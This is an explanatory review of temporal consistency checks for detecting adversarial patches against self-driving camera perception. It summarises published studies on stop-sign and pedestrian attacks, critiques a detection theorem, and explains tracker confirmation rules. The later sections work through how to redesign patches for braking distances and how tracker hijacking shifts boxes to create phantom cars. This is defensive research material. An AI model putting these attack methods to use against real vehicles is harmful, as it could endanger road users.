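# Temporal consistency across video frames for detecting adversarial inputs to driving perception

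## How a driving system reads video, and how its reading is attacked

Temporal consistency checking is a method of protecting the camera-based perception of self-driving cars against adversarial inputs, which are patterns that an attacker has optimised to make a neural network err. A human driver would often pay little attention to such a pattern. A driving camera records many frames a second, so each sign, car and pedestrian appears in many successive frames, and physics limits how much it can change from one frame to the next. For example, a stop sign does not turn into a speed-limit sign at 20 metres and back again at 15. A temporal check is any detector that raises an alarm because what the driving system perceives or does changes implausibly between frames.

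### From camera frame to brake pedal

Most published designs arrange the software as a chain of modules. In *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on driving perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) divide the chain into perception, planning and control, and point out that each module treats the previous module's output as correct. An early error therefore passes to the later modules. Many cars also carry lidar (laser ranging) and radar, but temporal consistency checks mostly concern the camera.

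The ego vehicle, meaning the car whose perception the check protects, approaches a stop sign on a city street at 25 mph, or about 11 metres per second. It covers the last 45 metres in four seconds, and its camera, which records 20 frames a second, captures about 80 frames of the sign in that time. A sign L metres wide and D metres away spans s = fL/D pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, so it looks twice as wide at 10 metres as at 20.

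Each frame goes to an object detector, a neural network such as YOLO or Faster R-CNN. For every object, the detector outputs a bounding box (the rectangle around the object), a class such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. The software then discards boxes with scores below a threshold. A standard detector processes each frame independently of the others.

The tracker links detections across frames. It estimates where the sign should appear next from earlier boxes, often with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that extrapolates motion and corrects the estimate with each new measurement. It then assigns the best-matching new box to the same object, and the resulting sequence of boxes is the object's track. Trackers usually start a track only after several detections in a row and delete it only after several misses.

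A prediction module then forecasts where each tracked object will go, which is trivial for a sign but important for a pedestrian at the kerb. The planner uses the tracks and forecasts to choose a path and speed, in this case stopping at the line. The controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car slows down, which changes what the camera records next.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, used stop signs to test how much a detection error at the start of this chain affects the car's behaviour at the end. They printed signs carrying published attack patterns, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each of four detectors missed the sign in each distance range. In a driving simulator, they then deleted sign detections at the measured rates and ran a real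 tracker, planner and controller on the detections that remained, with ten drives at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The most effective attack removed the sign from 71.2% of frames, averaged over distance, but none of the five attacks made the car run the sign in any drive.

Distance explains most of this. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres the sign was still detected in 90.4% of frames under one of the attacks, more than enough to maintain its track. The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect, because YOLO v2, the detector in that test, found no sign beyond 20 metres even when the sign was clean. Averaging its misses on the clean sign in the same way gives 66.4%, so the pattern itself added about five points. However, when Wang and colleagues redesigned the patterns around the distances that matter for braking, the share of drives in which the car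 ran the sign rose from zero to around 70% on average.

An end-to-end driving policy replaces the chain with a single neural network, trained on recorded or simulated driving to map camera images straight to steering and speed, or in some versions to a short path that a controller follows. The network need not output any boxes, classes or tracks. An attack on it therefore cannot hide a sign in the sense above, and targets the action instead, for example by pulling the steering to one side.

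### Hiding, appearing and misclassification

Attacks on the detector have three main goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, an appearing attack makes it report one that is not there, and a misclassification attack leaves the bounding box in place but changes the object's class. Attackers usually use an adversarial patch, which is a pattern they print, display or project, and published attacks have used all three methods.

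A sticker on a stop sign can lead a classifier to label it a speed-limit sign. Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), an algorithm by Eykholt and colleagues, optimises this kind of visual pattern to keep working under changing physical conditions, according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025). *VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists success rates of 84.8% and 100% for two versions of RP2 in road tests.

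A picture on a screen can make a detector report an object that isn't there. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a truck, showed pictures of people on it, and drove behind it with a dashboard camera. The detector reported a person in 63.2% of cases. When the monitor showed a stop sign, the detector reported one in 40% of cases. Their study was about misclassification, but they note that the monitor was too small and dim to cover the truck, so they were in effect creating objects.

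Short-lived adversarial perturbations (SLAP) can hide a sign from a driving system by using a projector to cast a pattern of light onto it. Han and colleagues report that the attack succeeds in hiding signs 77% to 89.5% of the time. Once the attacker switches the projector off, nothing remains on the sign.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines an adversarial sign as one that people and the model identify differently, so a genuine stop sign that a prankster plants by the road does not qualify. In its study of 121 participants, only 21% took its own generated patterns for normal signs, compared with 68% for a rival method's images that contained the word STOP. The distinction between adversarial and misplaced signs matters for temporal checks because a genuine sign in the wrong place looks and moves like a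 sign in every frame, so the checks may find no inconsistency.

Khan and colleagues list one more attack goal, "move-in, move-out", which is to move the tracker's box away from the object's true position. This corrupts the track, though the object may still be classified correctly.

### What the attacker can touch, and what the attacker knows

All three examples above are physical attacks that change the scene in front of the car. Some attackers instead interfere with the camera by shining a laser into it or using sound to disturb its stabiliser. A digital attack changes pixel values after the camera has recorded them. Much of the early research on adversarial examples used digital attacks and limited the size of the changes so that a person looking at the image would not notice them.

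Most driving studies leave out digital attacks. Man and colleagues argue that an attacker who can rewrite the camera's output is already inside the vehicle's network, and could as easily rewrite the list of detected objects or the driving decision. They also consider a cap on visible change pointless here, since no person inspects the frames. Catching such an intruder is a job for intrusion detection on the CAN bus, the wiring over which the vehicle's computers exchange commands. A physical attacker is limited instead by the size, position and brightness of the patch. The argument seems right as far as it goes, but success against faint digital noise doesn't show that a check can catch a sticker. Even physical attacks are often tested only on a computer. Khan and colleagues found real-world tests in only 15 of their 48 studies.

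Attackers also differ in how much they know about the perception model. A white-box attacker knows its architecture, parameters and gradients. A grey-box attacker knows some of this, perhaps the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker knows none of it, and typically optimises a pattern against a publicly available model in the hope that it will also fool the target model.

Attacks developed on one model often do not carry over to commercial cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, source model, sign type and car, 28 failed in every run. The other two hid a stop sign from one car model in all three runs. The tests were limited to three runs per combination, at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park, but they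 show that black-box attacks on production cars are possible and that a given one will probably fail.

For a defence, the knowledge that counts most is knowledge of the defence itself. An adaptive attacker knows that the check exists and optimises against it as well as against the perception model. A white-box attacker need not be adaptive: someone may hold every weight of the detector and have no idea that anything else is watching its output. Man and colleagues write the adaptive attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Given a video X, find the smallest change Δ such that

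detector(X + Δ) = target class, and check(X + Δ) = target class.

Without the second condition, which requires the track to look right, this is the ordinary attack. In practice, attackers turn each condition into a penalty, add both penalties to the size of the perturbation Δ, and minimise the sum with a standard optimiser. The two conditions can conflict, since the pixels that change the class may not be the ones that make the track look right, and a physical patch limits how many pixels the attacker can change.

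A threat model also states assumptions about what the attacker cannot do, and a detection rate holds only under those assumptions. Han and colleagues trust the car's GPS and motion sensors and assume that the adversarial object stands still, which excludes screens and projectors whose pattern changes as the car approaches. Man's group allows the attacker to compromise several sensors at once but trusts the car's own hardware and software.

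### Counting alarms

A check's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of attack-free cases that raise one. If TP attacks raise an alarm and FN do not, TPR = TP / (TP + FN). If FP attack-free cases raise an alarm and TN do not, FPR = FP / (FP + TN).

Han and colleagues ran their check on 20 attacked and 20 attack-free simulated drives in an urban setting, and varied its caution interval, the number of time steps for which it keeps adding up evidence after a first warning:

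| Caution interval (steps) | Attacked runs with alarm | Attack-free runs with alarm | TPR per run | FPR per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 95% | 0% |
| 100 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 100% | 0% |
| 120 | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 100% | 10% |

A longer interval gives the evidence more time to reach the alarm threshold, whether or not the drive is under attack. Plotting TPR against FPR as a setting such as this interval varies gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A perfect check reaches the top left corner, where TPR is 100% and FPR is zero, and a check that guesses at random stays on the diagonal. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect check and 0.5 for guessing.

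With 20 attacked runs and 20 attack-free runs, each run changes a rate by five percentage points, and an observed false positive rate (FPR) of zero doesn't show that the true rate is near zero. If the true FPR were 14% per run, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 20 attack-free runs.

Man's group calculates the true positive rate (TPR) only over attacks that fooled the detector. They compute the attacker's overall success rate as the share of objects misclassified multiplied by (1 − TPR), so an attack succeeds only if it both fools the detector and escapes the check.

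### Frames, tracks and runs

A "case" in these rates can be a frame, a track or a run (one whole drive past an object), and the three give different numbers for the same system. If a check raises a false alarm on 1% of frames, a ten-second run at ten frames a second gives it 100 chances to do so. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Real errors cluster because a bad angle or a patch of glare affects several frames together, so the figure for a run would normally be lower, and the per-frame rate alone isn't enough to calculate it. A check that wrongly flags 5% of tracks raises, on average, one false alarm for every 20 objects the car passes.

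Detection results therefore depend a good deal on the pooling rule, which turns frame-by-frame verdicts into one verdict per sequence. Han and colleagues compared their check with two other defences on ten-second runs at ten frames a second, and counted a run as detected if the other defence flagged a single frame or a stretch of frames. This rule favours the other defences' true positive rate, but it would also raise their false positive rate if applied to attack-free runs. Man and colleagues pooled other defences' verdicts more strictly, setting a threshold on either the proportion of flagged frames or the longest unbroken string of them.

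The attacker's success rate also depends on whether it is measured per frame or per sign, and switching from one to the other can raise or lower it. Three of the four cars in the commercial tests stored a detected sign until they had driven past its position, even if the sign had been out of view for a minute. Against such a car, a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when a detection could occur, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues give an example where both kinds of attack succeed in 50% of frames, but measured per sign, hiding succeeds 0% of the time and appearing 100%. Assuming five independent chances at 50% each gives nearly the same result: hiding succeeds with probability 0.5^5, about 3%, and appearing with probability 1 − 0.5^5, about 97%.

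### What a temporal check can compare

A temporal check needs some quantity that it can follow from frame to frame. The modular chain offers four, though an end-to-end policy may have no tracks to offer:

- pixels, through optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next
- tracks, whose boxes should change shape, position and class only as a real object of that kind would
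- predictions, where the check forecasts the next frame or state and measures the residual, the difference between the forecast and what the system then observes
- actions, meaning the steering, speed and braking of the ego vehicle itself

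## Why an attack might show up over time

All four kinds of comparison rest on the expectation that an attack will make something vary. The reasoning behind that expectation has five steps:

1. The car sees an object from many distances and angles as it approaches.
2. A physical pattern fools the perception model from only some of them.
3. The pattern's effect therefore comes and goes during the approach.
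4. It comes and goes more than the model's ordinary errors do.
5. A check that measures this variation can therefore tell an attack from normal driving.

The first step of the argument is geometric. The rest depends on how attacks behave on the road, where the evidence is more mixed than the defence papers suggest.

### How much of the approach one pattern can cover

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued early on, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, that adversarial patterns work only from certain distances, and they took this as a reason not to fear the attacks at all. They printed clean and perturbed pictures of stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, a YOLO detector found 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those carrying one attack's patterns. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the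 perturbed ones, so the patterns had almost no effect.

An attack can also get stronger with distance. Lu's group also attacked a sign classifier, and under one of those attacks it correctly read 47% of signs at 0.5 metres (67% when clean) but only 7% at 1.5 metres (30% when clean). They attribute this to the coarseness of the pattern. Fine detail blurs with distance while a coarse pattern survives, so each pattern works best at a particular distance.

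Lu's group optimised each pattern on a single digital image. Most later attackers use expectation over transformation (EoT), which randomly resizes, rotates and relights the pattern during optimisation and keeps the changes to it that help on average. Han and colleagues argue that EoT still falls short, partly because it ignores the background, which changes as the car moves. Consistent with this, Lu's group found that cropping clean signs out of their photographs cut the detector's success from 30% to 11%, so the detector was apparently using the surroundings.

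Their other complaint is that attackers usually sample the sign's size evenly over a range, whereas a car approaching at constant speed records more frames in which the sign is small. The sign's width in pixels is s = fL/D, where f is the focal length, L the sign's real width and D its distance, so the number of frames at width s is proportional to 1/s². If a sign grows from 30 to 416 pixels, 82% of evenly sampled training examples are wider than 100 pixels, but only about 25% of the frames from a constant-speed approach are. Han and colleagues drove towards a real stop sign from 50 metres, recorded 1,470 frames, and found the same concentration at small sizes.

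This is a fault in the older attacks and not a limit on what attackers can do. Wang and colleagues, who identified it in their 2023 simulation study, also repaired it. They sampled sizes in proportion to 1/s² and restricted them to the distances at which a missed sign affects braking. Their road measurements for one published hiding attack on YOLO v5 give the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign:

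| Distance to sign | Clean sign | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–40 m | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The redesigned pattern does stop working as the car gets close, as the argument requires, but it stops only once. Until the car is about 25 metres away, the detector finds almost nothing. Between 20 and 15 metres it finds the sign in half the frames, and after that it rarely misses. Detection of any sign coming into range improves this way, but here it happens about 15 metres late, which is about a second at 35 mph. The clean sign is, if anything, detected less steadily, since its detection rate is well above zero but well below 100% for 15 metres of road, against about 10 for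 the attacked sign. A check that looks for flicker would find little here, and would need some way to tell that the sign should have been detected sooner.

Other patterns fit the argument better. In their later study of commercial cars, Wang and colleagues measured three white-box hiding patterns at distances up to 30 metres. One fooled its detector in 74.5% of frames at 25 to 30 metres, 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres, and 88.9% within 5 metres. A car approaching a sign with that pattern would tend to miss the sign, detect it, then lose it again. But another pattern fooled its detector in at least 56.6% of frames in every distance range, and in 87.1% on average.

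Black-box patterns did worse. Against six detectors that the attacker had not optimised for, the three attacks together succeeded in 29% to 54% of frames in every distance range. This suggests that a temporal check is most likely to work against attackers who don't know the perception model, although an average over six detectors could hide steady success against one of them.

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are thin for the distances that matter to a driver:

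- In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), patches along the edge of a traffic sign succeeded close to 80% of the time in white-box tests. Success held up across viewing angles and fell with distance. The signs were small A4 prints, which the researchers think explains part of the fall.
- In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a person wore the patch and the team ran 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. The patch worked best from 1 to 1.5 metres and facing the camera, and less well 30 degrees to either side.
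- In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two printed bars covering about 19% of the surface on a real speed-limit sign, and photographed it from four distances between 76 and 458 centimetres. Four undefended classifiers misread it in 10 of 16 cases.

The furthest of these photographs was taken from 4.6 metres, roughly where the 2023 road recordings stop because the stop line leaves the camera's view. The photographs provide little evidence about the stretch from 40 metres to 15, in which a car decides whether to brake.

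The exception to this argument is a test in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), filmed from a car as it closed from 20 metres to zero on a pedestrian with either an A4 adversarial patch or a blank sheet on the chest. The detector reported the person with confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but it "fails completely" with the patch. The paper calls the test simple and acknowledges that not every condition could be controlled. With one pedestrian and one car, the test shows only that a steady effect is possible.

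### Nine attacks on video

Han and colleagues claim that steady attacks are infeasible. To support this, they reviewed other people's demonstration videos of what they count as nine state-of-the-art attacks, looking for moments when the effect lapsed. They report that none of the attacks stayed consistent over time.

The table behind this claim supports it only in part. It lists eleven methods but gives unsteady periods for only five: RP2, ShapeShifter, Nested-AE, Poltergeist and SLAP. These include three seconds of a SLAP video, five stretches of one to six seconds for Nested-AE, and all 27 videos of ShapeShifter's black-box tests. Han's group could not obtain the details for most of the remaining methods. Even the five include an exception, a Poltergeist video of a tunnel, where the group notes that the camera shakes badly.

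Han's group did not count how often the same detectors missed clean signs in the same footage, so the lapses cannot show that attacked objects vary more than ordinary ones. The videos are still decent evidence that published attacks up to 2023 usually had gaps, because the attackers chose the footage themselves and had good reason to pick videos in which their patterns worked well.

### Theorem 3.1

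The strongest statement of the inconsistency argument is Theorem 3.1 of VisionGuard (2024), which sets an upper limit on the chance that one fixed pattern fools every frame of an approach. Let p be the probability that the detector still gets the attacked object right in a single frame, so that the attack succeeds with probability 1 − p. The car records N frames of d × d pixels, and the object is w pixels wide when the car first sees it. Han and colleagues then claim that

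P(all N frames fooled) ≤ (1 − p)^n, where n = (2N/d) × (r + 1)

and r is ln(w/d) divided by ln((1 − p)/(2 − 3p)), rounded down. The exponent n grows in proportion to N, so the limit falls exponentially as the number of frames rises.

In the proof, Han's group treat detection as a yes-or-no question and imagine the car reversing away from the object, which multiplies the perturbation by a factor γ smaller than 1. They assume that the model's loss changes smoothly with its input and derive that once γ drops to (1 − p)/(2 − 3p), the attack's success rate from that distance is at most 1 − p. Here r is the number of times the object can shrink by this factor before it reaches the size at which it was first seen. They assign 2N/d frames to each size, which gives n frames in which the success rate is at most 1 − p, and finally multiply the probabilities together.

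Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the events are independent, and successive video frames are nearly the same picture. A car travelling at 25 mph with a 20-frame-a-second camera moves 56 centimetres between frames, so a sign 30 metres away grows by about 2% from one frame to the next. If the pattern fools the detector in one frame, it will very probably fool it in the next.

The difference this makes is large. Take an attack that succeeds in 95% of frames, and an approach of 70 frames, the number in Han's own illustration. Suppose that frames fall into blocks within which the attack either works throughout or fails throughout, and that different blocks are independent:

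| Frames per block | Independent chances to fail | Probability of fooling all 70 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 3% |
| 5 | 14 | 49% |
| 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 35 | 2 | 90% |
| 70 | 1 | 95% |

All five rows describe an attack with the same per-frame success rate. When successes tend to occur together, the chance of fooling every frame is at least the product of the per-frame probabilities. Without independence, the only safe upper limit on that chance is the success rate in the hardest frame.

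The formula printed in Han and colleagues' theorem allows the chance of fooling all 70 frames to be nearly as high as the chance of fooling one, though they describe it as extremely small. With images 416 pixels wide, a sign 30 pixels wide when first seen, and p = 0.05, the exponent n is about 1.3 and the upper limit on the chance of fooling all 70 frames is 93%.

Two of the modelling steps are also doubtful. Assigning 2N/d frames to every size spreads the frames evenly over sizes, the same assumption that Han's group criticise in EoT. Multiplying the perturbation by γ makes the pattern fainter with distance, whereas a real pattern mostly gets smaller. Blurring does make fine patterns fainter, but a coarse pattern can stay as effective or become more so, as in Lu's classifier test. In the proof, success falls or stays level as the car backs away, but in the commercial-car study by Wang and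 colleagues, the strongest white-box pattern fooled YOLO v3 in 84.6% of frames within 5 metres and 99.2% at 15 to 20 metres. The same detector had found every clean sign at 15 to 20 metres in the 2023 recordings.

Wang and colleagues use multiplication too, in a form that is easier to defend. Since most of the cars they tested stored a detected sign, Wang's group write the probability of hiding a sign from the whole system as

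SysHA = product over all distance ranges of f^(d/(nvt))

where f is the attack's per-frame success rate in one range, d is here the distance at which the car can first detect a clean sign, n is the number of ranges, v is the speed and t is the time that the car needs to register a sign. The exponent is the number of separate chances that each range gives the car. They average over values of t from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. At 1 second a chance spans 11 metres or more of road, and treating such stretches as independent is at least plausible. At 0.05 seconds, the time between two frames, the formula has the same problem as the theorem. On this measure the pattern that averaged 87.1% per frame succeeds against 45.1% of signs, and the other two succeed against 6.6% and 5.2%.

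So the theorem doesn't prove that steady attacks are infeasible. Observations still show that an attack's success usually changes with distance, but slowly, and by an amount that depends on the attack.

### What an attacker needs, and what the theorem leaves out

Most attackers also don't need to fool every frame. A car that detects a stop sign too late to stop will still run it. In the 2023 simulations by Wang and colleagues, a car at 35 mph needed about 20 metres to stop, and the redesigned pattern in the table above fooled the detector in about 98% of frames between 35 and 20 metres. At 20 frames a second, that stretch lasts about 19 frames. The car ran the sign in all ten drives, although the pattern hardly worked within 15 metres. Because the tracker tolerates some missed detections, the run of fooled frames must be mostly unbroken, and scattered successes elsewhere have no effect.

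In the same simulations, an attack's effect on the whole driving system depended heavily on where in the approach it succeeded. At 25 mph the car brakes later, so the pattern had to keep working until the car was about 10 metres away. It did not, and the car stopped in every drive. After Wang's group added a term that smoothed the pattern, the car ran the stop sign in one drive of ten. Designing the pattern for realistic sizes alone raised the share of drives with violations by about 20 points, and restricting the distances alone raised it by about 28, while the two changes together raised it by 70 on average. At 35 mph the redesigned attack still worked under three tracker settings and two braking strengths, causing violations in about 98% of drives, compared with 18% for the original.

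Pedestrians were easier targets than signs. In simulation, a published T-shirt pattern led the car to hit the pedestrian in about 47% of drives, and a redesigned version did so in about 82%. So the finding that published attacks do not make the whole system fail holds for the stop-sign attacks in that study, but not for attacks on pedestrians.

Wang and colleagues also deleted detections at random, which treats frames as independent and scatters the misses. Real misses cluster, and clustered misses are more likely to make the tracker lose the sign, so the simulations may understate what the original attacks could do. They also gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector.

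The theorem covers only a pattern that stays fixed, but a screen or projector can show one pattern to a distant car and another to a near one. Figures from Wang and colleagues suggest how much this could help an attacker. In a purely simulated test, they compared a pattern optimised for small apparent sizes with one optimised for the full range. Over seven distance ranges, the small-size pattern averaged 70.5% and the full-range pattern 51.9%, but within 5 metres the full-range pattern reached 98.6% and the small-size pattern only 6.7%. A display that showed the better of the two at each distance would average about 84%, with its worst result, 37.1%, at 5 to 10 metres. Nobody tested that combination, and a display with a pattern for each range could presumably do better.

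Finally, comparison with earlier frames cannot reveal an attack if the model misreads the object the whole time it is in view. The pedestrian with the A4 patch is one example. Another is a fake sign that the detector reports as soon as it comes into range, because a real sign would also appear at about the same distance. The inconsistency argument holds only if the model reads the object correctly at least once, early enough to be useful.

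### Consistent with what?

Researchers use "temporal consistency" for three different comparisons, and a steady attack does not defeat all of them equally.

The simplest check is for consistency with the previous frame. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) describes one that scores how similar the full sets of detections are in two video frames and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Optical flow makes the comparison fairer by accounting for motion between frames. With or without it, the check uses no knowledge of signs or pedestrians. It compares the model's current output with its output a moment ago, so it works only if the attack's effect varies from frame to frame.

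Checking an object's whole track against how such objects move is a stronger test. The check is whether a real car or person would produce boxes of those shapes along that path. Man's group built their defence against misclassification this way. If the model calls a walking person a car in every frame, the label never changes, but the box is still tall and narrow and moves at walking pace. The check needs a track, however, and an object that the attack hides completely doesn't produce one.

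Han and colleagues compare the ego vehicle's motion with a forecast from its own recent motion. They prefer this to checking detections because every combination of object type and perception model would need its own check, while a car responds to throttle and brake in much the same way whatever caused them. Position and motion sensors also keep working in conditions that blind a camera. However, the method requires the attack to make the detector's output unsteady enough to affect the throttle or braking. In one of their simulated drives, detections of an attacked stop sign kept dropping out, so the car failed to slow smoothly. If a car never detects the sign, it drives through at a steady speed, and the method could miss the attack.

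The definitions imply the following for four kinds of effect, assuming that nothing else in the scene changes:

| Effect of the attack | Comparison with earlier frames | Comparison with how such objects move | Comparison with the car's own motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of a sign comes and goes | Can find it | Little to find, unless the boxes also move oddly | Can find it if the car brakes and releases |
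| Sign hidden throughout | Nothing to find | No track to examine | Nothing to find |
| Person read as a car throughout | Nothing to find | Can find it | Nothing to find if the car reacts smoothly |
| False sign reported throughout | Nothing to find | Little to find, since signs stand still | Nothing to find if the car brakes smoothly |

All three miss a sign that stays hidden for the whole approach, and tuning would not change that. To notice the sign, the car needs information from outside the camera's history, such as a map that records where the signs are. For hidden pedestrians, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the camera's detections with lidar.

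## How trackers absorb brief errors

A temporal check detects flicker, but most driving software smooths flicker away before it reaches the planner. When a detector misses a sign in one frame, the cause is much more likely to be an ordinary error than an attack, so engineers build trackers that carry on as if the miss had not happened. This tolerates the error without flagging it, which would mean raising an alarm so that the car or a person can respond. A tracker may therefore defeat an attack outright without anyone learning that it happened.

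### Confirming and deleting a track

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough*, studied the standard design, called tracking by detection, which the driving platforms Baidu Apollo and Autoware both use. The tracker stores an estimated position p and velocity v for each object and repeats three steps at every frame. In one direction, with frames Δt apart, they are:

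1. Predict. The object should now be at p̂ = p + vΔt.
2. Match. The tracker compares predicted boxes with detected boxes by their overlap, which is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. It chooses the pairing with the best total overlap and rejects pairs that overlap too little.
3. Update. If the matching box is at z, the position becomes p̂ + α(z − p̂) and the velocity becomes v + β(z − p̂)/Δt.

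The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1. A Kalman filter calculates them from settings that describe how noisy the detections are, and it gives more weight to its own prediction when the noise is higher. If no box matches, the tracker skips the update and keeps the prediction.

The residual z − p̂ is the kind of number that a temporal check would compare with a threshold, but the tracker uses it only to correct its estimate. If a box lands too far away to match, the tracker treats it as a possible new object and raises no alarm.

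Two settings decide which objects reach the planner. The tracker confirms a new track after H detections in a row, and it deletes a track after R frames without a match, a limit known as the reserved age. The recommended values that Jia and colleagues use are 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. At 25 mph a car covers about 2 metres in 6 frames and 22 metres in 60. With these values, brief attacks turn out as follows:

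| Attack | What the tracker does | What reaches the planner |
|---|---|---|
| False pedestrian in 5 frames in a row | Never confirms a track | Nothing |
| False pedestrian in 6 frames in a row | Confirms a track and keeps it for up to 60 frames more | A pedestrian for up to 2 seconds |
| Tracked sign hidden for 59 frames | Continues the track from its predictions, then matches the sign again | The sign throughout |
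| Tracked sign hidden for 60 frames | Deletes the track, then needs 6 detections to start another | No sign until 0.2 seconds after it reappears |
| Sign hidden in every sixth frame from the moment it comes into range | Never gets 6 detections in a row | No sign at all |

The tracker completely defeats the attack in the first and third rows, but it doesn't raise an alarm in any of the five. The last row shows that the confirmation rule can also help an attacker. An attack must succeed without a break for two seconds to hide a sign that the car is already tracking, but it can hide an unconfirmed sign with only enough misses to break up the runs of detections.

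An attacker with a printed pattern can't choose which frames fail, so a more realistic case is a sign that the detector finds with probability q in each frame. If frames were independent, the average wait for H detections in a row would be

(1 − q^H) / ((1 − q) × q^H) frames.

At 30 frames a second, a tracker that needs six consecutive detections (H = 6) to confirm a sign would take an average of 9 frames (0.3 seconds) if the detector finds the sign 90% of the time, 25 frames (0.8 seconds) at 70%, and 126 frames (4.2 seconds) at 50%. These figures assume that misses are independent. Real misses cluster, which leaves longer runs of detections between them, so the real waits would be shorter. Even so, the figures fit the 2023 simulations by Wang and colleagues, in which a car at 30 mph never ran a sign that the detector still found in 90.4% of frames between 20 and 15 metres. At that rate,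 the tracker would confirm the sign after about 4 metres, just before the car had to brake.

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that only hides objects needs a success rate above 98.3%, or 59 frames in 60, to remove a tracked object, and that no published attack came near that rate. The per-frame rate is a poor guide, because an attack that fooled 59 frames in 60 at random would fool all 60 frames of a given stretch only about 36% of the time, while one that fooled every frame for two seconds and none afterwards would delete the track with a much lower average. The 98.3% threshold applies only to objects the car is already tracking, and only when R is 60. Jia and colleagues say deployed systems usually use smaller values of both R and H. With R = 5, which they also tested, hiding a sign for a sixth of a second would be enough.

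### Hijacking a track

Jia and colleagues exploit a drawback of a long reserved age in an attack they call tracker hijacking. The attacker causes the tracker to assign an object a false velocity, which the tracker then retains, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for it to drop the object.

The attacker puts a patch on a car and optimises it to do two things at once: stop the detector reporting the car's real box, and make it report a similar box slightly to one side. The false box must be close enough for the tracker to accept it as the same car, and otherwise as far away as possible. If M is the tracker's matching cost, which rises as overlap falls, the attacker looks for the shift δ that solves

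maximise M(box + δ, track), subject to M ≤ λ and overlap(box + δ, patch) > γ.

Here λ is the highest matching cost the tracker accepts. The γ condition keeps the false box near the patch, where the patch influences the detector most. The attacker repeats this frame by frame until the real box no longer matches its own track.

A worked example shows why this takes so few frames. Consider a car two metres wide, parked at the right-hand kerb, and a tracker that accepts an overlap of one third or more. Two such boxes offset sideways by x metres overlap by (2 − x)/(2 + x), so the tracker accepts offsets of up to one metre. Suppose α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, at 30 frames a second:

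- In frame 1 the detector reports the car one metre to the left of its real position. The tracker accepts the box, moves the track 0.4 metres left and gives it a leftward speed of 0.1 × 1 × 30 = 3 metres per second. It expects the car to be 0.5 metres left in the next frame. If the attack stopped now, the real box would still match and would pull the track back.
- In frame 2 the detector reports a box one metre to the left of that prediction. The track is now 0.9 metres left and moving at 6 metres per second, and the next prediction is 1.1 metres left.
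- In frame 3 the patch stops working and the detector finds the car where it really is. The real box is more than a metre from the prediction, so the tracker rejects the match.

The old track keeps moving into the road at 6 metres per second until its reserved age runs out, while the real car has no track until the detector has found it six times in a row. Jia and colleagues describe two attacks that exploit this. In a "move-in" attack, a parked car seems to pull out in front of the ego vehicle and stay there for up to two seconds, which could cause an emergency stop and a rear-end crash. In a "move-out" attack, the car ahead seems to leave the lane, and the tracker has no track at its true position for 0.2 seconds.

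The attack was tested on 20 clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset, half for each scenario, with the YOLOv3 detector and a Kalman filter modelled on a widely used open-source one. Hijacking a track took two to three consecutive fooled frames on average. With three, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while an attack that only hid the car succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless it lasted for the full reserved age. Those successes occurred because the ego vehicle changed heading while the car was hidden, so the car reappeared away from where the tracker predicted. With a single fooled frame, hijacking succeeded in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on the filter's noise setting. Moving a parked car in took fewer frames than moving a driving car out, because a parked car already moves backwards relative to the ego vehicle, and the false velocity differs more from that motion.

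The evidence is limited because the team altered recorded video and never printed a patch, chose the 20 clips by hand from 100 random ones, and had full access to the detector. They counted an attack as a success when the real box no longer matched any existing track, and did not simulate whether the car would then brake or crash. The ghost in a move-out attack lasts 0.2 seconds and may do little harm, since that is brief compared with the time a car takes to close on the one ahead. A car that appears to cut in for two seconds seems more serious.

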